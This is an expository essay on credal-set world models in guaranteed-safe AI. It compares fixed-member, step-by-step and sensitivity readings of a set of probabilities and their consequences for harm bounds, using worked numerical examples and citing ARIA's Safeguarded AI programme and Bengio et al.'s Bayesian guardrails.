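# What a credal-set world model asserts about the data-generating process

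## Sets of probabilities as world models, and the question they leave open

A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the same outcomes. Statisticians, economists and engineers use one when they know too little to settle on a single distribution. Some AI safety researchers want to describe an AI system's surroundings with a credal set, so that a proof about the system holds for every distribution in the set and does not depend on guessing which one is right. Such a description is a credal-set world model. The set alone does not specify how it relates to the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produces the observations, including how each observation depends on earlier ones. One distribution in the set might be the true one, several might apply in turn, or the set might only record someone's uncertainty about a single model.

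### Distributions, credal sets and a running example

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For an event that either happens (written 1) or does not (written 0), the probability p of a 1 determines the whole distribution. Observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when the same distribution governs each of them and none affects any other. If p is 0.4 and the observations are i.i.d., the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096.

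In the running example, an engineer knows only that p lies in [0.3, 0.7], and so has a set of distributions, one for each possible value of p. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Closed means that the set contains its boundary, which here is the distributions with p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For a 1, these are 0.3 and 0.7. The upper probability of an event always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, so in this example a 0 has the same bounds.

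Someone who instead spreads belief evenly over the interval has a single distribution, and gives the next observation a probability of exactly 0.5. This uncertainty is Bayesian, because the person can attach probabilities to it. A credal set can represent Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is ambiguity to which no probability attaches.

The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, described here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution can justify both. A set of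 distributions in which red has probability 1/3 and blue has any probability from 0 to 2/3 can make sense of both preferences if we also assume a dislike of ambiguity. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead attribute these choices to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds, which they can model with precise probabilities alone.

### World model, specification and verifier

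In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) brought sets of this kind into a general proposal for AI safety. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its environment. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier computes or bounds how far the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally with a proof that others can check. Without a world model, one can prove properties of how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not whether an output will harm someone.

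Their Appendix B makes this exact. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) for the set of all subsets of X. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

The world model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state. A policy π represents the AI system, mapping the history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next action. The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

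According to a footnote, the definition covers both the ordinary case, in which m always returns one precise distribution, and the case in which it returns a credal set. Strictly, it allows any set, whether or not it is closed and convex. The running example is close to the smallest model that fits the definition. It has one state, one action, two possible observations, and an m that returns every p in [0.3, 0.7].

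In another footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues explain what the sets are for. Many safety questions depend on what people will do, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose using nondeterminism in the automata-theory sense instead, where the model lists what may happen without weighting the possibilities. For each human, the world model may contain a set of behaviours, some of them random, and the verifier has to check the specification for every behaviour profile in the set. Suppose the running example describes whether a pedestrian steps into the road as a delivery robot approaches. The model then gives no forecast more specific than the interval, and the robot must be safe under every pedestrian behaviour the interval allows.

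### From one step to many

Safety specifications usually concern long runs, such as the probability that a robot hits anyone in a year. With a precise world model, extending one-step probabilities to long runs is routine. Given a policy and a starting state, multiplying the probabilities along each path gives exactly one distribution over whole histories.

This no longer works with sets. The function m returns a set at every step, and Appendix B contains no rule that links the member applying at one step to the member applying at the next. (People often say that "nature" settles which member applies, but nature here need not be an agent, let alone an enemy.) Since ψ takes the entire world model as its input, whoever writes ψ has to supply the rule, so two engineers who agree exactly on m can still compute different numbers.

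In two steps of the running example, the probability that the observations differ depends on whether the same unknown p governs both. If it does, and the observations are independent, the probability is 2p(1 − p), which lies between 0.42 and 0.5 for every p in the interval. If the first observation has probability p and the second has its own probability q, the formula becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which gives 0.58 when p = 0.3 and q = 0.7. A specification that caps this probability at 0.55 is therefore met under the first assumption but can be violated under the second, even though m is the same. For some events, both assumptions give the same range. The probability of two 1s in a row, for example, runs from 0.09 to 0.49 under either one.

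The definition does allow the state to carry the missing information. One could put the unknown p into the state, keep it constant, and have m return a single distribution once p is given. This is often a sensible way to build the model, but the modeller has then made the decision by hand, and someone who receives only the interval cannot recover it.

The paper gives mixed signals about which decision is meant. A "behaviour profile" sounds like a pattern of conduct that a person has from the start and keeps, whereas m presents its set again at every state and action. Elsewhere the paper says that one should assume "distributional shift" will occur, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. That is hard to reconcile with a single distribution that governs everything permanently, although a rich enough state could account for some of the shift.

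The same gap arises in programming-language theory. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) considers a small program that tosses a fair coin. On heads it picks red or green with an unknown bias, and on tails it picks red or blue with an unknown bias. The possible distributions over the colours depend on whether both branches draw from the same urn, and so share one bias. If they do, the distributions form a line from certain red to an even split between green and blue. If each branch has its own urn, they fill a larger region, which includes an even split between red and green. The size of the gap depends on the question. If green scores 10, blue −10 and red 0, the expected score is exactly 0 with a shared urn but can be anything from −5 to 5 with separate ones.

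They also proved that if unknown choices are anonymous, the usual rules for rewriting programs force the two programs to be equal. These rules allow swapping commands that do not depend on each other, deleting unused ones, and moving a command common to both branches of an if-statement in front of it. Their remedy is to name the choices, so that choices with the same name share one bias and choices with different names are unrelated. Liell-Cock and Staton built this into a working language in 2026. In one of their examples, a robot makes two moves, each with a success probability in [0.6, 0.9]. The moves have different names, so their success rates may differ, and the chance of reaching the goal after both lies between 0.36 and 0.81.

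Names solve only part of the problem. The 2024 paper allows only one draw from each unknown urn because it is not concerned with learning an urn's contents from frequencies. In the 2026 language, the compiler rejects a program that uses one name twice on the same path, since the programmer might mean either to reuse the value already drawn or to draw again with the same bias. Drawing again with the same unknown bias is the i.i.d. case, which is the subject of most of classical statistics and the first case in which repeated data can constrain the set.

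### What ARIA's programme wants from uncertain world models

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds much of this work. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59m in funding, according to the project page. Liell-Cock and Staton acknowledge its support in both of their papers. The theory teams listed on the page include Vanessa Kosoy's. Kosoy co-founded infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of distributions.

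*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original programme thesis, calls for a framework that covers both "probabilistic (Bayesian) uncertainty and nondeterministic (Knightian) uncertainty". The intended guarantee is that, for every plausible initial condition of the deployment environment, the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below some limit. Knightian uncertainty enters this guarantee only once, through the initial condition.

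In April 2024 ARIA followed with a call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offering up to £3.5m for the first year and expecting to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA wanted world models to combine probability, nondeterminism and partiality (roughly, that a process may fail to return any result). The call describes credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of probability and nondeterminism. Correctness means that the bound on harm holds for all models in a class, so the set now ranges over entire models. But ARIA also wanted systems that switch between modes through nondeterministic transitions, and that sort of choice can recur whenever the system reaches a switch. ARIA did not ask applicants to pick one of these interpretations. That is reasonable for a call meant to gather ideas, but it leaves "credal set" in the programme's early documents without a single meaning as a claim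 about the world.

ARIA (2025) has since dropped the programme's plan to fund machine-learning capabilities, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of them, and moved the £18m into tools for modelling and proof. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis by programme director Nora Ammann that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, keeps almost word for word the aim of a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty". Ammann also describes the frontier of the field as running from deterministic through probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models, and lists run-time monitoring of observations against the world model among the capabilities she wants.

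The theory teams are due to deliver a reference definition of the modelling languages, with formal semantics and composition operators, which are the rules for joining models together. A rule for joining one step to the next would belong among these operators. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its applications start with cybersecurity and are due to extend to areas such as power grids and medical devices as the tools mature, which suggests that the hardest cases for imprecise models will come late.

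### Three readings of one set

People who use credal sets interpret them differently. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) and Liell-Cock and Staton both start from a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The 2026 paper describes a robust Bayesian view in which the set contains an unknown "true" or "ideal" distribution. Liell-Cock and Staton treat every distribution in the set as plausible and none as privileged.

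Three readings cover most of what people mean:

- On the fixed-member reading, one unknown distribution in the set generates all the data, i.i.d.
- On the step-by-step reading, some member of the set applies at each step, and it may differ from the last.
- On the sensitivity reading, there is one precise model, and the set shows how conclusions move when an analyst varies it.

An urn of a hundred balls, between 30 and 70 of them black, can illustrate all three cases. Somebody may have filled the urn once, out of sight, and now draws from it repeatedly, replacing the ball each time. Somebody may instead refill it between draws, staying within those limits. Or an analyst may have estimated 50 black balls and want to know how much would change if the estimate were off by up to 20. Each time, the engineer writes down the same interval, [0.3, 0.7].

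The readings differ in what they assert about the data-generating process beyond the set itself, which data would refute them, and what kind of safety guarantee they can support.

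## One unknown distribution that never changes

On the fixed-member reading, the whole sequence of observations has the law "p repeated independently", written p^∞, for some unknown p in the credal set C. In the running example, any particular sequence of n observations with k ones then has probability

p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

Much of machine learning and robust statistics uses sets of distributions this way, to cover the error in estimating a single precise one.

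### Membership, constancy and independence

This reading adds three assertions to the bare set: p lies in C (membership), p never changes (constancy), and the observations are independent (independence). Any one of them can fail while the other two hold. If pedestrians step in front of the delivery robot with probability 0.8, independently each time, only membership fails. Constancy fails if p is 0.3 by day and 0.7 at night. Independence fails if the first observation is a fair coin toss and each later one repeats its predecessor with probability 0.7. Each observation on its own is still a 1 with probability 0.5, which is constant and inside the interval, but neighbouring observations agree 70% of the time instead of 50%.

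"Independent" and "identically distributed" can each mean more than one thing when a set of distributions replaces a single one. In *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, Couso, Moral and Walley (1999) describe two urns of ten balls, one with 5 to 8 red balls and one with 3 to 7, the rest white. They ask how probable it is that two balls, one drawn from each urn, have the same colour. If we know nothing about how the draws are related, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the draws are independent but someone paints the balls of unknown colour only after the draws, by an unknown procedure, it is between 0.21 and 0.79. If the colours are settled beforehand and the draws are independent in the ordinary sense, it is between 0.38 and 0.62. The fixed-member reading needs independence in the ordinary sense, which *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*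 (2013) considers reasonable when the set is supposed to contain a "true" probability.

"Identically distributed" can be read in two ways, which give different lower probabilities. In *Imprecise multinomial processes*, De Bock and de Cooman (2012) consider a coin whose probability of heads, p, lies in [1/4, 1/2], and calculate the lower probability that three tosses give either three heads or a head followed by two tails. They get 3/32 if the phrase means only that the same interval applies at each toss, whatever came before. If p also stays the same from toss to toss, as the fixed-member reading requires, the lower probability is 5/32, attained at p = 1/4.

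### Why convexity matters for sequences

If a bet on a single draw has no expected loss at p = 0.3 and none at p = 0.7, it has none at any weighted average of the two. Couso and colleagues conclude that a set of distributions and its convex hull (the set together with all weighted averages of its members) generally lead to the same choices among bets.

Two processes can give a single observation the same probability but give sequences different probabilities. Suppose the engineer has two candidates, so that C = {0.3, 0.7}. One process flips a fair coin once and runs the entire sequence at 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the result. Another flips the coin again before every observation, which produces an i.i.d. sequence at 0.5. Both give a single observation a probability of 0.5. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) use these same numbers in *Testing exchangeability* to point out that a single flip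 leads to sequences with 30% or 70% ones in the long run, never 50%. Flipping every time leads to 50% with probability one. The two laws already differ after two observations, since two 1s in a row have probability (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29 with a single flip and 0.25 with repeated flips.

The single-flip law is not i.i.d., because a 1 is evidence that the coin flip set p to 0.7, which raises the probability of another 1 from 0.5 to 0.58. The law is still exchangeable: for any t, reordering the first t observations never changes their joint probability. For example, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 are equally likely. De Finetti's theorem states that every exchangeable law for infinite binary sequences is a mixture of i.i.d. laws, as if p were drawn once at random and then kept fixed forever. A Bayesian with a prior over p models the data the same way. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) extends the theorem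 to lower previsions, the worst-case expectations that correspond to credal sets, so it also covers someone who thinks that order is irrelevant but cannot settle on a prior.

A modeller can therefore make C = {0.3, 0.7} convex in two ways. The first is to take the convex hull of the two sequence laws, which adds only laws where a single flip of a coin, of any bias, chooses p for the whole sequence. This is harmless because a set and its convex hull have the same lower and upper expectations, as *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) notes. The modeller also can't detect the addition from one run of data, because the observations look i.i.d. whichever p the coin selects. Ramdas and colleagues call it futile to test i.i.d. laws against their mixtures.

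Suppose the probability of a one is either 0.3 or 0.7 and is the same for every observation. Replacing this pair with the whole interval before forming the i.i.d. sequences adds new candidates, including p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, the probability that 1,000 observations contain between 450 and 550 ones is above 0.99. Under either original candidate, or any mixture of their sequence laws, it is practically zero. An engineer who has two candidate models but supplies an interval because the software expects a convex set therefore makes a different claim about the world.

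### How data narrow the set

Because the same p governs past and future, past observations are evidence about what comes next. Suppose the engineer logs 1,000 approaches and sees a pedestrian step out in 310 of them. The estimate of p is 0.31, with a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1000), or about 0.0146. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.281 to 0.339. The model already restricts p to [0.3, 0.7], so the remaining range is about [0.3, 0.339].

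The upper probability of two 1s in a row then falls from 0.49 to about 0.115. With 3,100 ones in 10,000 trials, the interval would be about [0.301, 0.319]. But the procedure misses the true p in about 5% of repetitions, and a guarantee computed from the narrowed set has to allow for that. The data can also contradict the reading. With 200 ones in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval is about [0.175, 0.225], which does not overlap with [0.3, 0.7].

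The calculation uses only the number of ones, because every sequence with the same number has the same probability under p^∞. Had all 310 pedestrians stepped out in the first 310 trials, the engineer would have arrived at the same interval, although nobody looking at that log would believe in a constant p. (Tests for drift look at the order.)

Narrowing the interval this way can make a sound model unsound. If the pedestrians step out with probability 0.3 by day and 0.7 at night, and half of 1,000 trials happen at night, the count will be close to 500 and the 95% interval close to [0.47, 0.53]. The original interval covered both probabilities, but the narrowed one covers neither, so at night the robot faces a probability that the verifier no longer checks. More data would narrow the interval further around 0.5.

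### When no member is true

Bayesian learners assign each candidate a prior weight and multiply it by the probability that the candidate gave to the data. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, the result is the posterior. If no candidate is true, the weights still add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that, for i.i.d. data, they gather near the candidate closest to the truth in relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability of a 1 is q, the relative entropy from q to p is

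D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average amount per observation by which the log-probability of the data under the truth exceeds that under p.

If q is 0.2 and the candidates fill [0.3, 0.7], the nearest one is 0.3. After 1,000 trials with 200 ones, the data favour 0.3 over 0.35 by a factor of more than a trillion. The learner is nearly certain of a wrong value and can't detect the error from the posterior alone. How much the error matters depends on which outcome is dangerous. An estimate of 0.3 is cautious if a 1 is the accident, but if a 0 is the accident, the learner puts its probability at 0.7 when it is really 0.8.

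*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows through examples that the posterior may not concentrate near the closest candidate even when the prior puts weight there. *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence* (Fuchs, 2026) cites work by Grünwald and van Ommen on "badly misspecified" models, for which Bayesian learning can be inconsistent.

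A different failure occurs when two candidates tie for closest to the truth. Suppose only 0.3 and 0.7 have prior weight, in equal shares, and the truth is 0.5. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by the same amount, so six more 1s than 0s gives odds of about 161 to 1. The number of 1s minus the number of 0s follows an unbiased random walk, so the posterior swings from near-certainty in one candidate to near-certainty in the other infinitely often. If every value in the interval is a candidate, there is no tie, because 0.5 is among them.

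### Harm bounds from a Bayesian posterior

Dalrymple and colleagues name Bayesian induction as the theoretical answer to learning a world model from data, but warn that exact induction is usually intractable. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what safety guarantee Bayesian induction could provide. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who correctly foresees harm. Deferring to the most alarmed member would be safe but could block nearly everything, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory by its plausibility.

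Formally, there is a countable collection of theories, each of which is a probability distribution over observations. One of them, τ*, is true and has positive prior weight. Let w(τ) be the posterior weight of theory τ, and h(τ) the probability of harm that it gives to a proposed action. In the i.i.d. case the result takes three steps:

1. As data accumulate, w(τ*) tends to 1 with probability one. From some time N onwards, τ* therefore has more weight than any other theory.
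2. Choose the theory τ̃ that maximises w(τ) × h(τ), a theory that is both plausible and alarming.
3. After time N, w(τ*)h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃)h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*)h(τ*). Dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the true probability of harm is no greater than the one under the chosen theory.

The theorem does not specify how large N is, and before N the rule can be less cautious than a weighted average. Suppose three theories put the probability of harm at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The products of probability and weight are 0.18, 0.15 and 0.07, so the rule selects 0.3, while the weighted average is 0.4. If the true probability is 0.5, both are too low.

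The theorem also requires the set of candidate distributions to be countable. The interval [0.3, 0.7] contains uncountably many values, and a prior cannot give positive weight to each of them. An engineer could use the 41 values 0.30, 0.31, …, 0.70, but then the theorem applies only if the true p is exactly one of these. For smooth families with a few parameters, standard theory shows that the posterior concentrates around the true value. This is not the same bound, but it is good enough for many purposes.

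The non-i.i.d. result no longer assumes that individual observations are independent or share one distribution. Each theory is now a probability distribution over the entire history, so it can include drift or dependence. The true theory is still one fixed, unknown member of a set, but the set now contains whole processes. Two such theories can agree from some point on, so the data may never be enough to tell them apart, and the weight of the true theory need not tend to 1.

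Bengio and colleagues show that if the true theory generates the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The reciprocal of the posterior weight is a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises in expectation. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale reaches λ times its starting value with probability at most 1/λ. Setting λ = 1/δ gives the bound.

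A guardrail based on this ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, that theory stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the true probability of harm is at most the largest probability that any kept theory gives. With equal prior weights on the 41 values and δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 0.0012.

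This bound is weaker because it can fail with probability δ and may stay loose forever. But it applies from the first observation, with no unknown waiting time, which makes it more useful for safety.

Both rules were tested on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 candidates, and the true one is always among them. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. For large α, it also usually underestimated the harm of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. With equal weights on the 1,024 candidates, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. An α that small is in the overcautious range, so the setting supported by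 a theorem would have been the least useful in this experiment.

### Doing without the true theory

Both bounds assume that the true theory is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues note that in the i.i.d. case, the convergence result still holds if one replaces the true theory with the candidates nearest to it in relative entropy. The bound on true harm does not carry over, because the nearest candidate may understate the danger, as the learner above did with 0.7 in place of 0.8. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note, argues that checking the assumption for an open-ended system means checking that its world model is adequate, which is the original safety problem. This seems right for open-ended systems, but it is too pessimistic for narrow ones, where an engineer may have physical reasons for the candidates and can at least discover some errors, as with the 200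 ones in 1,000 trials.

Later work from the same group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), keeps the assumption by requiring at least one correct causal model among the candidates. The paper defends this by allowing models of any length in natural language, mathematics and code, which should be able to express every known scientific theory. But its prior gives exponentially less weight to longer descriptions. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, a true theory 100 bits longer than the simplest one starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of the simplest theory's weight, and α in the 2024 bound would have to shrink in proportion. Unlike the 2024 bound, the 2026 guarantee limits harm as calculated from the ideal posterior. It leaves open whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

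*Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Burgess and Cohen, relaxes the assumption. Its models may abstain. For example, a weather model makes predictions only when the next observation concerns the weather. If one partial model is accurate, the combined predictions converge to accuracy at the times when that model is active, and a harm bound holds at those times with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee does not require any model to be correct about everything, but it does not apply when no accurate model is active.

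For online reinforcement learning, *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires only that one candidate be closer to the true dynamics than all the others, by a fixed margin, in every state and for every action. This sits awkwardly with a fine grid of candidates, where the truth may lie halfway between two neighbours. (Infra-Bayesianism is another response to the same difficulty.)

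One could also require only that the uncertainty set be pessimistic enough, not that it contain the truth. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) observes that a system stays safe even when the true dynamics lie outside its uncertainty set, provided that the worst case in the set is at least as bad as reality. This condition is much easier to meet, but Bayesian learning can cause it to fail. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.8 and the candidates are 0.7 and 0.9. The pair is pessimistic enough because 0.9 exceeds the true probability. But 0.7 is closer to the truth in relative entropy, and after 800 harmful outcomes in 1,000 trials its likelihood is more than a hundred million times that of 0.9. The learner then gives almost no weight to 0.9, the candidate that kept the system safe.

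## A distribution chosen anew at each step

On the step-by-step reading, the conditional probability of the next outcome lies in the credal set at every step, whatever has happened so far. If x₁, …, x_t are the observations up to now, the running example becomes

0.3 ≤ P(next observation is 1 | x₁, …, x_t) ≤ 0.7, for every t and every possible history.

An engineer who adopts this reading claims only that the probability remains in the interval at each step. Within the interval, it may stay constant, drift, jump at nightfall or depend on what just happened.

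This reading keeps the fixed-member reading's assertion that the distribution belongs to the credal set, and applies it at every step. It drops the assertions that the distribution stays constant and that observations are independent. It therefore allows pedestrians who step out with probability 0.3 by day and 0.7 at night. It also allows the process in which each observation repeats the previous one with probability 0.7, because the next observation is then a 1 with probability 0.7 after a 1 and 0.3 after a 0. Both readings exclude pedestrians who step out with probability 0.8, because that distribution is outside the set.

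### Oblivious and adaptive choice

If the whole sequence of probabilities p₁, p₂, … is fixed in advance, the choice is oblivious. The observations are then independent but need not share a distribution. If each probability may depend on earlier observations, the choice is adaptive. The step-by-step claim allows adaptive choice unless the engineer explicitly excludes it.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts that each pedestrian will do what the last one did. It then makes a mistake whenever two successive observations differ. If one fixed member of the credal set generates every observation, the probability of a mistake is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.50, as before.

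With oblivious choice, the probability is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The earlier example, p = 0.3 and q = 0.7, gave 0.58, and no allowed pair gives more. The formula is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed, so its maximum over the square of allowed pairs occurs at a corner. The corners with p = q give only 0.42.

With adaptive choice, q can depend on the first observation. If q is 0.3 after a 1 and 0.7 after a 0, the second observation differs from the first with probability 0.70, whatever the value of p.

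For longer runs, one can find the upper probability of an event by working backwards. Let U(h) be its upper probability after history h. At the end of the run, U(h) is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if not. At every earlier point,

U(h) = max over p in [0.3, 0.7] of [p U(h, 1) + (1 − p) U(h, 0)].

The maximum is at p = 0.7 if a 1 makes the event more likely than a 0 does, and at p = 0.3 if a 1 makes it less likely. For the event that two observations differ, U(1, 1) = 0 and U(1, 0) = 1, so U(1) = 0.7. By symmetry U(0) = 0.7, so the value at the start is also 0.7. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower probability, 0.3. *IID* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) derives this recursion for lower probabilities in a general credal set.

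Each set of laws contains the one before. An i.i.d. law is an oblivious law with p₁ = p₂ = …, and an oblivious law is an adaptive law that does not depend on the history. Both inclusions are strict, since an oblivious law can have p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.7, and in an adaptive law the second probability can depend on the first observation. Epstein and Schneider illustrate this dependence with a coin whose probability of heads lies in [1/3, 2/3], and is 2/3 after heads but 1/3 after tails.

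Mixing oblivious laws cannot make a mistake as likely as adaptive choice can. If a hidden coin flip selects one of several oblivious laws, the probability of a mistake is the average of its probabilities under those laws, none of which exceeds 0.58. The mixture still belongs to the adaptive set, because after any history the conditional probability of a 1 is a weighted average of numbers in [0.3, 0.7]. For the same reason, the adaptive set contains every exchangeable law in which nature draws p from the interval once and keeps it.

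The gaps widen quickly as the run gets longer. The upper probability that ten observations alternate throughout is about 0.002 with a fixed member, 0.028 with oblivious choice (0.7 and 0.3 in turn) and 0.040 with adaptive choice.

Some quantities have the same range on all three readings. The expected number of 1s in n steps, for example, runs from 0.3n to 0.7n. The probability of an event also has the same range on all three if changing a 0 to a 1 can never stop the event from occurring, as with "at least one pedestrian steps out today". A step in one of Epstein and Schneider's proofs shows that, even among adaptive laws, the i.i.d. law with p = 0.3 makes such an event least probable. The i.i.d. law with p = 0.7 makes it most probable. This is why the probability of two 1s in a row had the same range, 0.09 to 0.49, whichever assumption the engineer made.

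When a distribution is chosen anew at each step, the choice can depend on past outcomes but not on future ones. Suppose each draw comes from its own urn of ten balls, three certainly black and three certainly white, and somebody paints the other four only after seeing both draws, as in the urns of Couso and colleagues. The two drawn balls must then match only if both were certainly black or both were certainly white, which has probability 0.18. Otherwise the painter can make them differ, so the upper probability that the colours differ is 0.82, which is higher than any step-by-step choice of distributions can give.

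### Indistinguishable without being identical

A person can have reason to use the same interval at every step without believing that the same probability applies each time. Epstein and Schneider describe someone who is about to see a series of coins tossed. She knows the coins are unrelated and has the same information, perhaps very little, about each. She has no reason to treat any coin differently from the others, but she also has no reason to think they are alike. A Bayesian who assumes i.i.d. tosses can't express this view. By the law of large numbers, that Bayesian is certain from the start that the frequency of heads will converge to one known number.

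They also found choices that reveal whether a person thinks the coins are identical or may differ. The person can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the first two tosses are heads then tails, a bet that pays 1 if they are tails then heads, and a hedge that pays ½ if either order occurs. If the coins are identical, the hedge has the same expected value as either bet, because both orders have probability p(1 − p). If the coins may differ, a person who judges bets by their worst-case expected value prefers the hedge.

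The interval [0.3, 0.7] shows how much the hedge is worth, with a 1 in place of heads:

| Reading | Probability that two observations differ | Guaranteed value of the bet on 1, then 0 | Guaranteed value of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed member | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Oblivious choice | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adaptive choice | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The Bayesian who knows the coins' common probability learns nothing from the tosses because there is nothing left to learn. The person facing indistinguishable coins also learns nothing, because that person, as Epstein and Schneider put it, does not understand how the coins differ well enough to form a theory about it. The 310 ones in 1,000 trials that narrowed the interval to about [0.3, 0.339] on the fixed-member reading leave it at [0.3, 0.7] on the step-by-step reading, because nothing in the past limits the next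 choice. The robot that met equal numbers of pedestrians by day and at night therefore cannot arrive at an interval around 0.5 that contains neither the daytime nor the nighttime probability.

Whether oblivious or adaptive choice is more sensible depends on the application. Epstein and Schneider grant that independent laws with different probabilities arguably suit experiments that happen side by side. An example would be a thousand robots, each in a different town, meeting one pedestrian each at noon. Adaptive choice seems more sensible for a single robot that meets the same neighbours every morning, since they may have learned that it always brakes.

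### One choice per environment

A distribution can also be chosen once for a whole data set, which is an intermediate case between a probability that never changes and one that may change at every step. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, assume that a learner has several training sets, each drawn i.i.d. from its own distribution. The learner builds a credal set from them. A new data set is then drawn i.i.d. from some distribution in the credal set, possibly different from all the earlier ones. If pedestrians in five towns step out at rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot enters a sixth town expecting an unknown rate in that range that stays the same throughout the town.

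The fixed-member reading applies within each town, so data collected there narrow the interval. Two successive pedestrians in one town differ with probability at most 0.50. The last pedestrian in one town and the first in the next can differ with probability 0.58, or 0.70 if the choice of town depends on the robot's latest observation.

Caprio and colleagues also allow the distribution to change once within the new data set. They start from a standard bound for a finite collection H of prediction rules, at least one of which never errs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that best fits n examples has an error rate of at most (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For 1,000 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.01. They also derive a tighter version that uses the credal set. If the distribution changes after k examples, they fit one rule to the examples before the change and another to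 those after it. The bound on the sum of the two error rates is n²/(k(n − k)) times the standard bound. With 1,000 examples, that factor is 4 if the change comes halfway through and about 11 if it comes after the first 100.

Fitting separate rules before and after a change requires knowing when the change happened. More changes also leave fewer examples in each stretch. If the distribution may change at every step, each stretch has only one example, and the standard bound on the error rate is 9.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound tells us nothing. This kind of learning needs some stability in the environment.

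Caprio and colleagues also bound the error when the rule is applied under a different member of the set from the one that generated its data. This adds to the bound the set's diameter in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members assign to the same event. For [0.3, 0.7] the diameter is 0.4, which is too large for most safety purposes. The framework also assumes that the new distribution lies in the credal set, and they leave guaranteeing this to future work.

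### Rectangular sets and consistent plans

The recursion for U(h) relies on rectangularity, a property Epstein and Schneider defined in *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003). A new law can be formed by combining the next-step distribution of one law in the set with continuations from other laws in the set, possibly a different law for each outcome of that step. The set is rectangular if it contains every law formed this way. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls the borrowed continuations "alien" conditionals.

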